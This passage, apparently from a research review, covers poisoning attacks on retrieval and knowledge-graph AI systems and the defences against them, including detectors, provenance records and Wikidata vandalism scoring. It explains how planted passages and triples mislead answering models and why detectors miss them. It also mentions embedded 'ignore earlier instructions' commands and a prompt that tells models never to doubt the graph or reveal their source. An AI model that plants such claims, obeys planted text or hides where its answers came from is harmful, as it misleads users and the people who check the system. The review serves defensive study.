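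The size of the effect is also uncertain. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, which fits a set of 20 questions, so the fall from 95% to 50% may be from 19 correct answers to 10. If so, the true accuracy after the attack could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%.

Inconsistent extraction may also have caused some of the damage to the graph. The graph of the war article lost about 274 of its 379 links after the attack changed 60 words, or more than four links per word. Language models don't always extract the same triples from the same text, so two graphs built from the same unaltered article would also differ. Wen and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it's unclear how many of the lost links the attack removed.

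They tested three detectors, and all of them did very badly:

| Detector | Attack on chosen answers: precision / recall | Attack on the whole graph: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 8% / 6% | 5% / 4% |
| Language model as judge | 14% / 12% | 12% / 10% |
| Similarity to the original passage | not tested | 8% / 6% |

The language model was the best detector, but it missed about nine in ten of the altered passages, and at least six in seven of its flags were wrong. This isn't surprising, since each altered passage still reads well and sits in a genuine document.

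The similarity detector is an odd choice because it needs the original passage, and anyone who has the original can compare the two versions word by word and list all 60 changes. Similarity in meaning is also a poor measure here because the attack is designed to preserve meaning. An owner who keeps old copies of the documents would find the changes easily, although most changes to a regularly updated document, such as a Wikipedia article, are legitimate edits.

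Wen and colleagues didn't compare GraphRAG with text retrieval, so their results don't show whether the graph made the damage worse. It may have done so for the attack on pronouns and names. A model that reads the altered passage directly can often work out from the surrounding sentences who "he" or "the leader" is, while a graph stores whichever referent the extraction model assigned. Testing the same 60 changes on a text-retrieval system would settle this.

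The LogicPoison attack makes another kind of small change, swapping entities for others of the same type. Replacing one city or company with another leaves the grammar intact and produces triples that pass a type check. Critics of structure worry most about this kind of falsehood, though LogicPoison plants it in the text instead of the graph. Other passages about the same entities might still contradict the altered ones.

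### Resistance without detection

In all of these studies, a low attack success rate can have several causes, only some of which would help someone looking for planted claims. The extraction model may have dropped the claim, the search may not have retrieved it, or the answering model may have received it but given another answer.

Chen and colleagues report enough figures to roughly separate the last two. With LightRAG's local search on the cancer guidelines, planted text was in the top ten results for 69% of the questions, and KEPo succeeded on 57%. If every success came from those questions, the system failed to retrieve the planted text for about 31% of the questions, and retrieved it but didn't adopt the attacker's answer for another 12%. With global search, the shares were about 22% and 36%. These are estimates, because LightRAG may use more than ten results.

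A warning could have come only from questions where the model read the planted claim and didn't adopt it, and the systems weren't designed to give one. When the search doesn't retrieve a planted claim, there is no more reason to flag it than the thousands of genuine claims that also weren't retrieved. Wrong answers often lead people to look for the cause, so a store that produces few of them can accumulate planted claims for a long time.

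The HoG-GRAG defence works at a later stage and checks each step of the system's reasoning. This could expose a step that nothing in the graph supports. But a planted triple does support its step, so the check would need evidence from elsewhere to reject it. A person could at least use the steps to find which triples to examine, whereas finding the relevant passages is harder when a model has answered from several pages of prose.

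Jiang and colleagues come closest to comparing detection directly. They found that a language model judged whole documents more accurately than the triples extracted from them. The size of that gap is doubtful, but its direction is plausible because extraction removes much of the information a detector could use.

### What extraction does to the clues in a text

The clearest loss in converting text to a graph is the style of the original passage. A language model writes the triples and short descriptions in its own words, so a perplexity score for those descriptions measures how the extraction model writes. A garbled passage and a fluent one can produce the same triple. This matters mainly for clumsy attacks, which a filter could have caught before extraction, because perplexity was already close to useless for detecting fluent falsehoods in the original text.

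The echoed question also disappears. As Chen and colleagues point out, a question isn't a statement, so it usually gives the extraction model no complete triple to record. Losing the question removes the clue that let a one-line program find all of PoisonedRAG's original passages. It also weakens the attack, because the attacker included the question to make the search rank the claim higher.

Embedded instructions mostly don't reach the graph, for a similar reason. A command to ignore earlier instructions contains no entities or relations, and Chen and colleagues found that attacks of this kind did poorly against GraphRAG. But the extraction model still reads the whole passage, so an owner who wants to detect such commands, or protect the extraction step from them, has to check the text before extraction.

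Repetition that helps expose a planted claim in a text store can make the same claim look reliable in a graph. Five passages that make the same false claim stand out in a text store as a tight cluster, but a graph system may merge them into a single relation, which removes the cluster. If the system also counts how many passages support each relation, the five copies look like five sources that agree. The trustworthiness index of TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues, for example, would give the relation a higher score for this agreement. According to Wen and colleagues, one of GragPoison's strategies is to repeat relations to strengthen them.

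Converting text to triples probably loses some of the tone and hedging too. The planted passage about rectal cancer cites a vague report and says that recent studies have "shown limitations" in the standard methods, and a careful reader might find both suspicious. A triple that links PET scans to rectal cancer as a diagnostic method contains neither. Some systems keep a description with each relation, which may preserve part of the wording, but a neutral description is likely to sound more certain than the original.

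Contradiction is the only clue that extraction might strengthen, because extraction can bring together two claims about the same subject. But the extraction model must give both claims the same subject and the same relation. A graph without a fixed list of relations may link a subject to Moscow by "headquartered in" and to Stockholm by "runs its fleet from", and a program that compares values under one relation would find no conflict. A strict schema would fix this but would discard everything that doesn't fit it.

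Extraction also creates a new clue. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary planted passages tend to form small communities with weak links to the rest of the graph. An owner could list such communities for inspection, but none of these studies tested this as a detector. Legitimate documents on obscure subjects would cause false alarms because they would form small communities too, and KEPo avoids the pattern by tying its claims to existing entities.

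These losses can be reversed if the system keeps the original passages and records which passage each triple came from. In GraphRAG, the answering model can still receive some of the original wording. An owner can also run the filters for style, duplicates and commands on the documents before building the graph, and then use the graph to look for conflicts. The filters need the original wording and the conflict check needs the triples, so the filters can't be run on a store that keeps only the triples.

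## Experiments that use records of where a claim came from

A fluent lie or a well-typed false triple may show no sign of being false, but a checker can still look at who made the claim, when, and in which document. This information doesn't depend on the wording of a passage or on how well a triple fits its neighbours, so it might expose planted claims that other detectors miss.

### How a source gets attached to a claim

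A bare triple holds only a subject, a relation and an object, so it has no room for a source. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) lists several ways to add one. The traditional method is reification, which creates a new entry that stands for the statement. For (Aeroflot, headquarters location, Stockholm), the graph would hold an entry such as "statement 17", with separate triples for its subject, relation, object and source. One sourced claim therefore takes at least four triples.

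A named graph is a set of triples with a name, and the owner attaches the source to the name. The set may contain one triple or a million, so the precision of the record depends on how finely the owner divides the data. RDF-star, an extension of the web's standard format for triples, allows a triple to be the subject of another triple. The Stockholm triple can then have its own "source" relation that links to a web address.

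A nanopublication keeps a claim, its provenance and its publication details in three separate small graphs. This separation helps against planted falsehoods because the cited source and the person who entered the claim may deserve different amounts of trust. Wikidata also attaches references to each statement, along with a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated, so editors can mark a claim they doubt as deprecated instead of deleting it.

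A text store can keep an address, an author and a date with each passage, so one record covers every claim in the passage. If a newspaper article quotes a false press release about Aeroflot, the record lists the newspaper, and a reader has to find the press release in the text. A triple in a knowledge graph could list the press release as its own source, but only if the extraction step recorded it.

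### What accurate source labels are worth

Liang and colleagues tested source labels on GraphRAG. They gave each entry in the document collection an added sentence rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. The success rate of their GragPoison attack on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. Letting the model use more of its own knowledge had lowered it by only about two percentage points.

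The labels appear to depend on knowing which text was planted, since Liang and colleagues describe no method for deciding that a source is questionable. Their result therefore estimates how much very good labels help, but doesn't show that anyone can produce them. An owner with labels this accurate could delete everything rated 3.

Real labels would be wrong some of the time. As a rough guide, suppose that the attack succeeds on 45.7% of questions when the planted text has a 3 and on 89.2% when it has a 5. If the owner labelled the planted text correctly for 80% of the questions, the overall rate would be

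0.8 × 45.7% + 0.2 × 89.2% ≈ 54%.

If the owner got it right for only half of the questions, the rate would be 67%. This estimate leaves out the harm from rating genuine sources too low, which would weaken the true claims.

Even with the accurate labels, the attack still succeeded on nearly half of the questions. A rating of 3 out of 5 is a mild warning, and the extraction model may not have copied it into every description in the graph. Liang and colleagues suggest storing the scores with each entity and relation, using them to rank search results, and telling the answering model to express uncertainty when equally trusted sources conflict. That last step could help users detect the attack, not just help the system resist it, because they would see a warning. They didn't build this because it would require re-engineering GraphRAG.

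### Scoring the sources of cyber-threat reports

Security researchers have tried to produce such scores automatically. Security teams collect public reports about malware and software flaws, and almost anyone can publish one. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) warned that fake reports could poison systems that turn public reports into knowledge graphs.

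Careful reading may not be enough to catch fake reports. *Dynamic Pipeline for Cybersecurity Information Extraction and Understanding*, a set of project slides, describes a test in which ten threat analysts with at least 15 years of experience judged 280 reports written by GPT-2. They marked only 60 (21%) as fake. Current models are far stronger than GPT-2, so fakes are probably harder to recognise now.

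In *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, Khurana, Mittal, and Joshi (2018) scored the credibility of Reddit posts about security.

Three annotators judged each post, and the researchers kept 1,206 posts on which the annotators mostly agreed. Their system combines a model that uses the words of the post with one that mostly uses facts about the post and the poster, such as votes, the age of the account and the reputation of linked websites.

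On a balanced test set, where guessing would be right half the time, the combined system was right 71.5% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% using the words alone and 58.0% using only the facts about the post and poster. The combined system wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the credible posts. The labels were people's judgements of credibility, and none of the posts was known to be planted, so the test provides little evidence about a deliberate attacker with an old, respectable account.

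Mitra, Piplai and colleagues, in *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs* (2021), put source information into the graph. Each report has an identifier that links to its web address, which in turn links to the publisher, author, date and type of document. They give blogs a preset score of 0.3 and give 0.7 to after-action reports, which are detailed accounts of incidents, usually from established organisations. They reason that a tweet recommending an Adobe Acrobat update should count for less than an Adobe bulletin that contradicts it.

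The rest of the score seems to depend on how often the author or publisher appears in the graph, which would give higher scores to people who publish a lot. Mitra and colleagues demonstrated the system on two reports about the malware Pegasus and Dark Caracal, with example queries such as which malware the after-action reports mention. They didn't plant any fake reports or measure a detection rate.

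Their design also has a weakness that matters for planted claims. It links each entity to the reports that mention it, but doesn't link the relation between two entities to any report. Suppose a genuine report mentions Pegasus and a security product in separate paragraphs, and a fake blog claims that the product stops Pegasus. After the system merges the two documents, both entities link to both of them, but the false relation has no recorded source. A user could easily conclude that the genuine report supports it.

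Attaching sources to relations solves this only if the system keeps every source when it merges duplicates. If it stores only an average score, a relation with one source at 0.7 and another at 0.3 gets 0.5, and nobody can tell which report supplied what.

### Planted claims with a respectable source

A score based on reputation fails when a false claim comes from a trusted source. Khurana and colleagues mention a case in which hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 145 points in two minutes. The tweet's source record would have been accurate, and a reputation score would have rated the tweet highly.

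Planted falsehoods can also enter a knowledge graph through scientific papers, another respectable source. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues built a graph of drugs, diseases and genes from 3,818,528 papers. Researchers use such graphs to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. Yang and colleagues had language models write false abstracts that promoted chosen drugs, then added them to the collection one at a time. Adding a single abstract moved the promoted drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested.

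Extraction removed even very obvious clues. In a separate test, the researchers took genuine abstracts, swapped in the names of an unconnected drug and disease, and replaced some of the other words at random. With 60% of the words replaced, each of four extraction methods still linked at least 20% of the drug-disease pairs.

When Yang and colleagues added one false triple directly linking a drug to a disease, the share of promoted drugs in the top ten of the ranking rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. The false abstracts don't always create that direct link, so a person who looks up the drug and the disease may find no planted triple between them.

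A planted paper would have a title, authors, a date and a web address, just like a genuine one. Yang and colleagues put the abstracts into the collection themselves, so they didn't test how often a journal or a preprint server (a site for papers that haven't been through peer review) would reject them. They found that a graph built from preprints was easier to distort than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles, and they attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers. This finding is about how well the papers already in a graph withstand a false one, not how well peer review keeps false papers out.

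GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the false abstracts, even at a strict setting. In a collection of 3.8 million papers, even one false alarm per 1,000 genuine papers would produce about 3,800 false alarms.

A simpler warning based on source records could flag any triple that rests on one paper. It would catch a single planted abstract, but it would also flag many true new findings. Yang and colleagues found that new and rare drugs were the most vulnerable to the attack, and these drugs probably often have only one paper about them.

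### Checking that the source supports the claim

Whether a source made a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. The table shows Vitali and Pasqual's examples of the four combinations. Giorgio Vasari, the biographer of Renaissance painters, died in 1574, more than three centuries before Picasso painted *Guernica*. The last column gives the result of a support check, which compares the claim with the text of its cited source.

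| Claim and cited source | Did the source make the claim? | Is the claim true? | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* (Vasari) | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Picasso painted *Guernica* (Vasari) | No | Yes | Fails |
| The Earth dates from 4004 BC (Archbishop Ussher) | Yes | No | Passes |
| The Earth dates from 4004 BC (Einstein) | No | No | Fails |

A support check can detect a false triple that an attacker has attached to a genuine page, because the page doesn't contain the claim. It doesn't help when the attacker also wrote the page, which is the usual case for graphs built from text.

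Vitali and Pasqual note that people can't check the sources of a large graph by hand, so software has to do it. Valletta, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-CTI*, tested something close to such a check on threat reports. Six setups, each combining a search method with a language model, labelled each of 5,303 sentences from 65 reports with the attack techniques it described, using the standard catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. The system stored every label with the sentence, the model and the run that produced it.

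At the loosest level of agreement, 25.3% of the answers matched the experts' labels (precision), and they covered 88.2% of those labels (recall). When all six setups had to agree, precision rose to 90.6% and recall fell to 16.3%. So at the loosest level, about three quarters of the claims had a complete source record but cited a sentence that, according to the experts, didn't support them.

Agreement among the six setups helps catch extraction errors, but it is a poor test for planted claims. If a fake report clearly describes a technique, all six should extract it and agree, because they process the same document. Checking whether a report is genuine requires other documents with independent sources.

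### Tracing a wrong answer back to its cause

Source records can also help after an attack has succeeded. When somebody notices a wrong answer, they need to find the claim behind it. If the answer came from a database query on a graph, software can trace it exactly. Gaur, Bhattacharya and Bedathur (2020), in *How and Why is An Answer (Still) Correct?*, give an example in which a query looks for professors and the people who have written papers with their students. One of the answers pairs Stonebraker with Ramakrishnan. Each triple has a number, and the software records the origin of this answer as

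e₂·e₃·e₆·e₈·e₁₇ + e₂·e₃·e₅·e₁₄·e₁₇.

Each product is a set of triples that together produce the answer, and the plus sign separates two ways of reaching it. If triple 5 is false, a checker replaces e₅ with 0. The second product becomes 0, but the first still supports the answer. If triple 3 is false, both products become 0 and the answer has no support left. The checker has to examine at most seven triples.

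Gaur and colleagues' system, HUKA, updates these formulas when the graph changes. The update took about a second on two large public graphs. HUKA doesn't judge whether any triple is false.

A language model's answer doesn't come with such a formula. The model may ignore some of the triples it receives, as the systems in *RAG Safety* often did, or rely on what it learned in training, so the retrieved triples are only possible sources of a false answer.

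In text retrieval, a checker could look for planted passages by removing one retrieved passage at a time and asking the question again. This would probably fail if five planted passages made the same claim, because the other four would still produce the wrong answer. Giving the model one passage at a time should work better, because in Dahal and Xiong's tests at least one planted passage nearly always produced the attacker's answer on its own. This method needs one extra answer per passage, and it may fail on questions that need facts from several passages.

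In a graph built from text, the checker first finds the false triple and then the passages that supplied it. If the system merged five planted passages into one triple and kept a link to each, the checker could trace one wrong answer to all five. In a text store, a checker who found one passage would have to search for the other four, although the duplicate filters described earlier could help.

### Whether text could carry the same records

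Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from the source records, which a text store could hold too. Liang and colleagues wrote their labels as ordinary sentences in the documents, and Khurana and colleagues scored posts before any system turned them into triples. Valletta and colleagues report that they could answer seven questions about matters such as provenance and trust using their graph, but not fully using a flat list of outputs. The list was minimal, though, and they acknowledge that adding information to it or reprocessing it could close the gap, so the comparison mainly shows the value of keeping detailed records.

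A graph makes some uses of source records easier. If the graph lists both Moscow and Stockholm as Aeroflot's headquarters, a checker can compare the sources, perhaps the airline's own website and an anonymous blog, to judge which value is wrong. A text store also records both sources, but someone first has to notice that the passages disagree.

Removing a bad source is easier in a text store, where the owner can delete every passage that came from it. In a system like GraphRAG, a language model may have worked the false claim into descriptions of entities and summaries of communities. The owner would then have to find and rewrite those as well, or rebuild the graph.

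The most informative missing experiment would test the same trust labels in a text-retrieval system and in GraphRAG, with the same planted passages and questions. Liang and colleagues report the labels' effect only for GraphRAG. If the labels reduced the attack success rate by as much with text retrieval, the defence's benefit would not come from the graph's structure.

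## Whether structured form makes a false claim more believable

Critics of structured form argue that a planted claim gains credibility once it is in a graph. Some widely used software does assume that whatever a graph has accepted is true. Language models and people might also believe a claim more readily as a triple, a table or an infobox (the panel of facts beside a Wikipedia article) than as a sentence. The evidence on language models mostly goes against this, and there is hardly any evidence on people.

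### Instructions to trust the graph

LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a function for answering questions from Neptune, Amazon's graph database. A model turns the question into a database query, the software runs the query, and a model then puts the result into words. The documentation for *create_neptune_opencypher_qa_chain* gives the default prompt for that last step. The prompt describes the results as "authoritative, you must never doubt it" and instructs the model not to correct them from its own knowledge or mention that its answer came from supplied information. *Authoritative Answers*, a lesson from the graph database company Neo4j, teaches nearly the same instruction.

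The wording addressed a practical problem. In LangChain's 2023 change *Update Cypher QA prompt*, a contributor explained that the model sometimes refused to answer even though the query had returned the information. The contributor had tried many versions with fewer instructions, but they didn't work properly.

The prompt's wording is the same whether the owner has checked every triple against a strict schema or none of them, so the software treats presence in the graph as a sign of truth. Even a strict check would justify little of this trust, because passing one is almost no evidence that a claim wasn't planted. If the graph places Aeroflot in Stockholm, the model has to answer "Stockholm" even if it would otherwise have answered correctly, and the user doesn't learn that the answer came from a database.

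Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, took questions with answers in Wikidata and gave a model either the correct part of the graph or a copy in which the triples leading to the answer pointed to a wrong entity. Llama 3.1 8B could answer some of the questions correctly without any graph. When given the wrong graph, it answered 12% of these correctly and 20% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 68%.

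AdaCAD, a method that strengthens the influence of the supplied material on the model's wording, raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 70%. Using it is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of telling a model never to doubt the graph. It also gave the best results of all when the graph was correct, which helps explain why developers might want it.

Pham and Tran give one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for none, then multiply the average by 100. If the graph is right for a share π of the questions, the score of a fixed method is

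S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its score with correct graphs and S(0) its score with wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, a newer model, methods that mostly followed the graph scored between 64 and 72 on correct graphs and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Suppose that a method scores 70 and −65. If 1% of the questions meet a wrong graph, its average falls only from 70 to about 68.7. A developer who tests it on ordinary questions would see little reason to remove the instruction. But an attacker chooses which questions to corrupt, and for those π may be close to 0 however clean the rest of the graph is.

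Text systems can have the same problem, because a developer can tell a model to rely only on the retrieved passages. Graph systems also vary. Microsoft's *Manual Prompt Tuning* documents that GraphRAG fills its answer prompt with data tables from its index, so claims that began as prose reach the model in structured form. A copy of one of these prompts on the Chinese technology site Zeeklog allows the model to add relevant general knowledge and tells it to list the data behind each point. If GraphRAG still uses that wording, the model can contradict a planted triple, and the user can use the listed data to trace a claim.

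### Whether doubt travels with the triple

A system could protect its users by passing on doubts about a triple along with the triple. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) stores some of the information this requires. For each fact, it keeps the exact supporting words and a score for how consistently the model extracts that fact when it reads the passage several times. When two values clash, it labels the clash as a real change over time, a probable error in one of the two, or insufficient or inconsistent evidence.

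The paper warns that the extraction score "measures stability, not factual truth". The score would be high for any clearly worded claim, as would the agreement between setups in Valletta and colleagues' test. Passing the score on as a measure of confidence could therefore make a clearly worded falsehood look more credible than an awkwardly worded true claim.

Other systems settle the disagreement before the answering model sees it. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026), which builds graphs from complex documents, prompts a model to compare conflicting triples with their source passages, keep the correct one and discard the rest. If both seem equally valid, the model should prefer the more specific or credible source. This removes the falsehood if the model chooses correctly, but a wrong choice removes the true value, along with the conflict that might have alerted someone to the error.

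For conflicts over time, the model instead adds dates to the relation so that both triples can stay, and marks the conflict as unresolved if the sources contain no dates. A falsehood presented as an update, like the story of Aeroflot's move to Stockholm, would probably be handled this way and leave no sign that anyone disputes it.

Pham and Tran's own system makes the conflict more visible. The model first writes notes on the subject from its own knowledge, and a small trained network assigns a confidence to each note. The answer then reports both the graph's claim and the model's, and a final step picks one or abstains. On questions the model could answer without the graph, writing the notes first raised the share of correct answers when the graph was wrong from 8% to 67% for Qwen and from 12% to 32% for Llama. The gains disappeared where the model lacked the knowledge, as with the small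 supplier.

Source ratings can also convey doubt about a claim. In Liang and colleagues' test, accurate ratings roughly halved the success of an attack on GraphRAG.

### Language models choosing between prose and structure

Early work on what convinces language models tested only prose. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one page for each side and recorded which page its answer followed. Adding an opening sentence stating that a page was about the question made the model follow that page noticeably more often. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had no effect or made the model slightly less likely to follow the page. The models were from 2023 and included GPT-4 and Llama 2. If relevance still matters this much,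 a triple has an advantage because its subject and relation nearly repeat the question.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, tested the effect of form directly. They started with 4,000 true claims and three false alternatives to each, with a supporting passage for every claim. GPT-4o-mini converted many of the passages into sets of triples, tables or infoboxes. The researchers checked 600 of the conversions by hand and found the facts intact in 592. Ten models then answered questions using two conflicting pieces of evidence, which were in different forms and in random order. To exclude prior knowledge, the researchers asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and used only the questions it never got right.

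The table gives averages over the ten models. The first two columns of figures leave out answers that included both claims, so 50% would mean no preference. The first and last columns are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Structured form, against prose | Followed the structured claim | Same, with matched facts in both | Answer included both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 51% | 34% | 11% |
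| Table | 27% | 40% | 13% |
| Infobox | 29% | 24% | 8% |

On average, no structured form made false claims clearly more believable than prose did. Tables and infoboxes made them clearly less believable. Triples were about as believable as prose in the main test, where five models leaned towards triples (all four Qwen models and the larger Gemma) and five towards prose. When the facts were matched, triples were also less believable than prose.

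Part of the difference between the two results for triples may come from the number of triples used. In a separate test, models followed the triples 33% of the time when there were four, 41% when there were eight and 47% when there were twelve. A single planted triple would probably persuade a model less often than a group of triples supporting the same claim, but a group is also easier to notice.

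The critics' argument suggests that correct form should itself inspire trust. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing brackets, colons and separators with random characters without changing the facts. They conclude that models treat clean structure as a sign of reliability. Their counts support this for tables and infoboxes, where all ten models followed the clean version more often than the most damaged one. But for triples, eight of the ten followed the damaged version slightly more often. Against prose, GPT-4o-mini followed clean triples 31% of the time and badly damaged ones 26%, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 32% to 33%. So clean formatting seems to make triples little or no more believable. The test only varied punctuation, though, so it doesn't show how a model would react to being told that a triple had passed a schema check.

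The last column matters more for detection, because an answer with both claims could alert the user to a conflict. About 30% of answers included both claims when both pieces of evidence were prose, 11% when one was prose and the other triples, and about 53% when both were sets of triples. This is some support for the argument that structure puts contradictions side by side. It also suggests that giving a model triples and passages together may hide conflicts that either form alone would have shown.

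The 53% probably overstates how often a model detected the contradiction. Liu and colleagues describe these answers as acknowledging it, but the judging model only classified whether an answer agreed with one claim, the other or both. An answer that lists two posts for a politician counts as agreeing with both claims, even if it presents both as true.

### Sources, repetition and the kind of task

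A triple from a database also comes with an implied source, and the source may matter more than the form. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations. Every claim was in a table, so only the source labels differed. The models preferred a claim with any named source to one marked as having none. Most ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

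Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the order. An attacker who plants several copies might therefore overcome a good source label. None of the labels described a database or a validated record, so it's unclear where a knowledge graph would rank. The closest was perhaps a label like "Civil Registry", one of the invented agencies.

The ranking of forms probably isn't fixed either. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave vision-language models, which read images as well as text, a chart and a written report that supported different answers. They blurred the image or scrambled letters in the text, then measured how far each model moved away from the damaged source. On 229 such conflicts, all six open-weight models moved further when the chart was damaged, and replacing the chart with a picture of a plain table didn't change this. On arithmetic problems,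 five of the six moved further when the text was damaged. Two much more recent commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern as the six on the chart conflicts. The experiment measured how models respond to illegible evidence, not how much they trust a form, but it's a reason not to assume that Liu and colleagues' percentages hold for every task.

Models better at graph reasoning lost more points to planted triples, but they lost about the same proportion of their scores as weaker models, so the larger drop doesn't show that they found the triples more believable.

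### People

No published experiment on human readers seems to keep a false claim the same and vary only whether it appears as prose, a table, a triple or a knowledge panel (the box of facts a search engine shows beside its results). The nearest research is on the credibility of sources and media. Schuster and colleagues trace it to a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss, and describe later work that asked people which they would believe if newspapers, television and radio gave conflicting reports. Wan and colleagues cite studies in which people judged web pages by the reputation of the source, their own prior beliefs, the quality of the argument and the look of the page.

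These findings could point either way. A knowledge panel looks tidy and official, and people who trust the search engine may trust the panel too. But Wan and colleagues say that people value scientific references, and a bare triple has none. Both possibilities would need to be tested.

### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers could write each of a few hundred false claims as a sentence, a triple, a table row and an infobox entry, all with the same content and source label. Each reader would see a given claim in only one form, and some would also be told that the claim had passed an automatic check. The researchers would record whether readers believed each claim and whether they flagged it as suspect when asked to look for errors. They would also include true claims, to distinguish readers who can spot falsehoods from those who doubt everything.

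The experiment could test both models and people, though models would be far cheaper to test. If 40% of people believed a false claim written as a sentence and 50% believed it written as a triple, and each person judged one claim, the experiment would need about 385 people per form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether structured form makes a false claim more believable to language models. Their results pool cases where the structured claim was true with cases where it was false, but they could separate the two by re-sorting their existing data. They always showed the models two conflicting claims, so the results don't cover a planted claim that nothing contradicts, which is likely where a graph has gaps. The models were small or date from 2024 and 2025.

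### Short claims are easier to check

Defenders of structure can reply that even if a triple were more believable, it would also be easier to check. Liu and colleagues, for example, converted into triples an invented news report that a politician, Marie-France de Rose, sits in the European Parliament. The report runs to several paragraphs, with vote totals and a quotation from Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a real French politician. The first triple made from it is (Marie-France de Rose, holds_position, member of the European Parliament), which anybody can compare with the Parliament's list of members in a minute or so.

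The conversion also removed details that a suspicious reader could have checked. None of the ten triples includes Mélenchon's quotation, and a search for it would probably have found nothing. A longer false text is more persuasive in some respects, but it contains more details that could reveal it is false.

The reply also depends on the reader seeing the triple. A system with LangChain's default prompt gives the user a fluent sentence with no mention of its source, so only someone who inspects the graph benefits from the explicit claim. Printing the triple and its source under each answer would take a developer little work.

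## Evidence from Wikidata and Wikipedia

Researchers made nearly all of the falsehoods in the experiments described so far, but Wikidata and Wikipedia contain falsehoods that users entered for their own reasons. The two sites are unusually easy to compare because the Wikimedia Foundation supports both, they run on the same software, and almost anyone can edit either. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) reports that virtually all of Wikidata's users are also active on Wikipedia or another Wikimedia site. Most of the people who vandalised Wikidata had vandalised Wikipedia first.

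The research on both sites is about vandalism, meaning deliberate damage, which overlaps only partly with planted claims. Typing random letters into a description or deleting a birthdate is vandalism, for example, but doesn't plant a claim. People who want a false claim to be believed have a reason to make the edit look ordinary, which most vandals don't seem to try to do. Detection rates for vandalism on these sites are therefore probably higher than they would be for careful falsehoods.

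### How volunteers and software review edits

An edit to Wikidata or Wikipedia goes live as soon as somebody saves it, and volunteers called patrollers check it afterwards. They work from a feed of recent changes and from watchlists, which alert them to changes in entries they follow. In early 2016, people made about 80,000 edits a day to Wikidata and bots another 200,000, far more than the patrollers could read. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore built a scoring service called ORES, so that patrollers can start with the edits most likely to be damaging. Wikidata also has an abuse filter, a set of hand-written rules (89 of them in 2016) that tags suspicious edits for review.

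Sarabadani and colleagues cite a study which found that when Wikipedia's automated tools were offline, patrollers took longer to revert vandalism and readers viewed vandalised articles twice as often.

The scoring models learn from edits that other editors undid, since nobody has a list of all the false claims. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) used 24 million edits and labelled 103,205 of them as vandalism because somebody had undone them with "rollback", a function that only privileged editors have. When the team checked a sample by hand, 86% of the labelled edits were vandalism, and so were about 1% of the others.

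That 1% matters because there are so many other edits. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) describes a corpus that had grown to 82 million edits, with about 198,000 rolled back and an estimated 800,000 cases of vandalism missed. If these figures are right, the labels contain about 170,000 real cases, less than a fifth of all the vandalism. A perfect detector would flag about 970,000 edits, but a test based on these labels would count 800,000 of them as false alarms and put the detector's precision at 18%.

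The estimate is rough because the hand check covered 1,000 edits and can have found only about ten missed cases. Sarabadani and colleagues seem to contradict it, since they found only 17 cases of vandalism in a sample of 10,000 edits, and their model gave all 17 very high scores. But they read only 100 randomly chosen edits from each lower band of scores. Even if 1% of the edits in a band were vandalism, more than a third of such samples would contain no vandalism.

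Their own labels have a different gap, because they marked every edit by a trusted user as harmless, even if somebody had reverted it. The model therefore learned to treat falsehoods from trusted accounts as good edits, and the test scored this as correct. They marked a reverted edit as vandalism if its author had no special rights on the site. Of 100 such edits that they read, 68 were vandalism, 24 were honest but damaging and 8 were good.

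### Scoring edits to Wikidata

Heindorf and colleagues' 2016 detector used 47 features of each edit and reached a ROC AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.865 for the abuse filter. Its area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, was 0.491, compared with 0.265 for the filter. Flagging edits at random would score about 0.004, because 0.4% of the edits in the corpus were bad.

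The filter still did well for a set of hand-written rules. It tagged about 122,000 edits, 40% of which were vandalism, and caught nearly half of all the labelled vandalism. The result may be partly circular, because tags draw patrollers' attention to edits, and the labels come from patrollers' rollbacks.

They divided the features into content features, which describe what the edit changed, and context features, which describe who made the edit, which entry it was on and what kind of action it was. The table shows how well each group performed with an untuned version of the model.

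| Features | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.735 | 0.141 |
| Context only | 0.870 | 0.289 |
| Both | 0.894 | 0.342 |
| Both, in the final tuned model | 0.991 | 0.491 |

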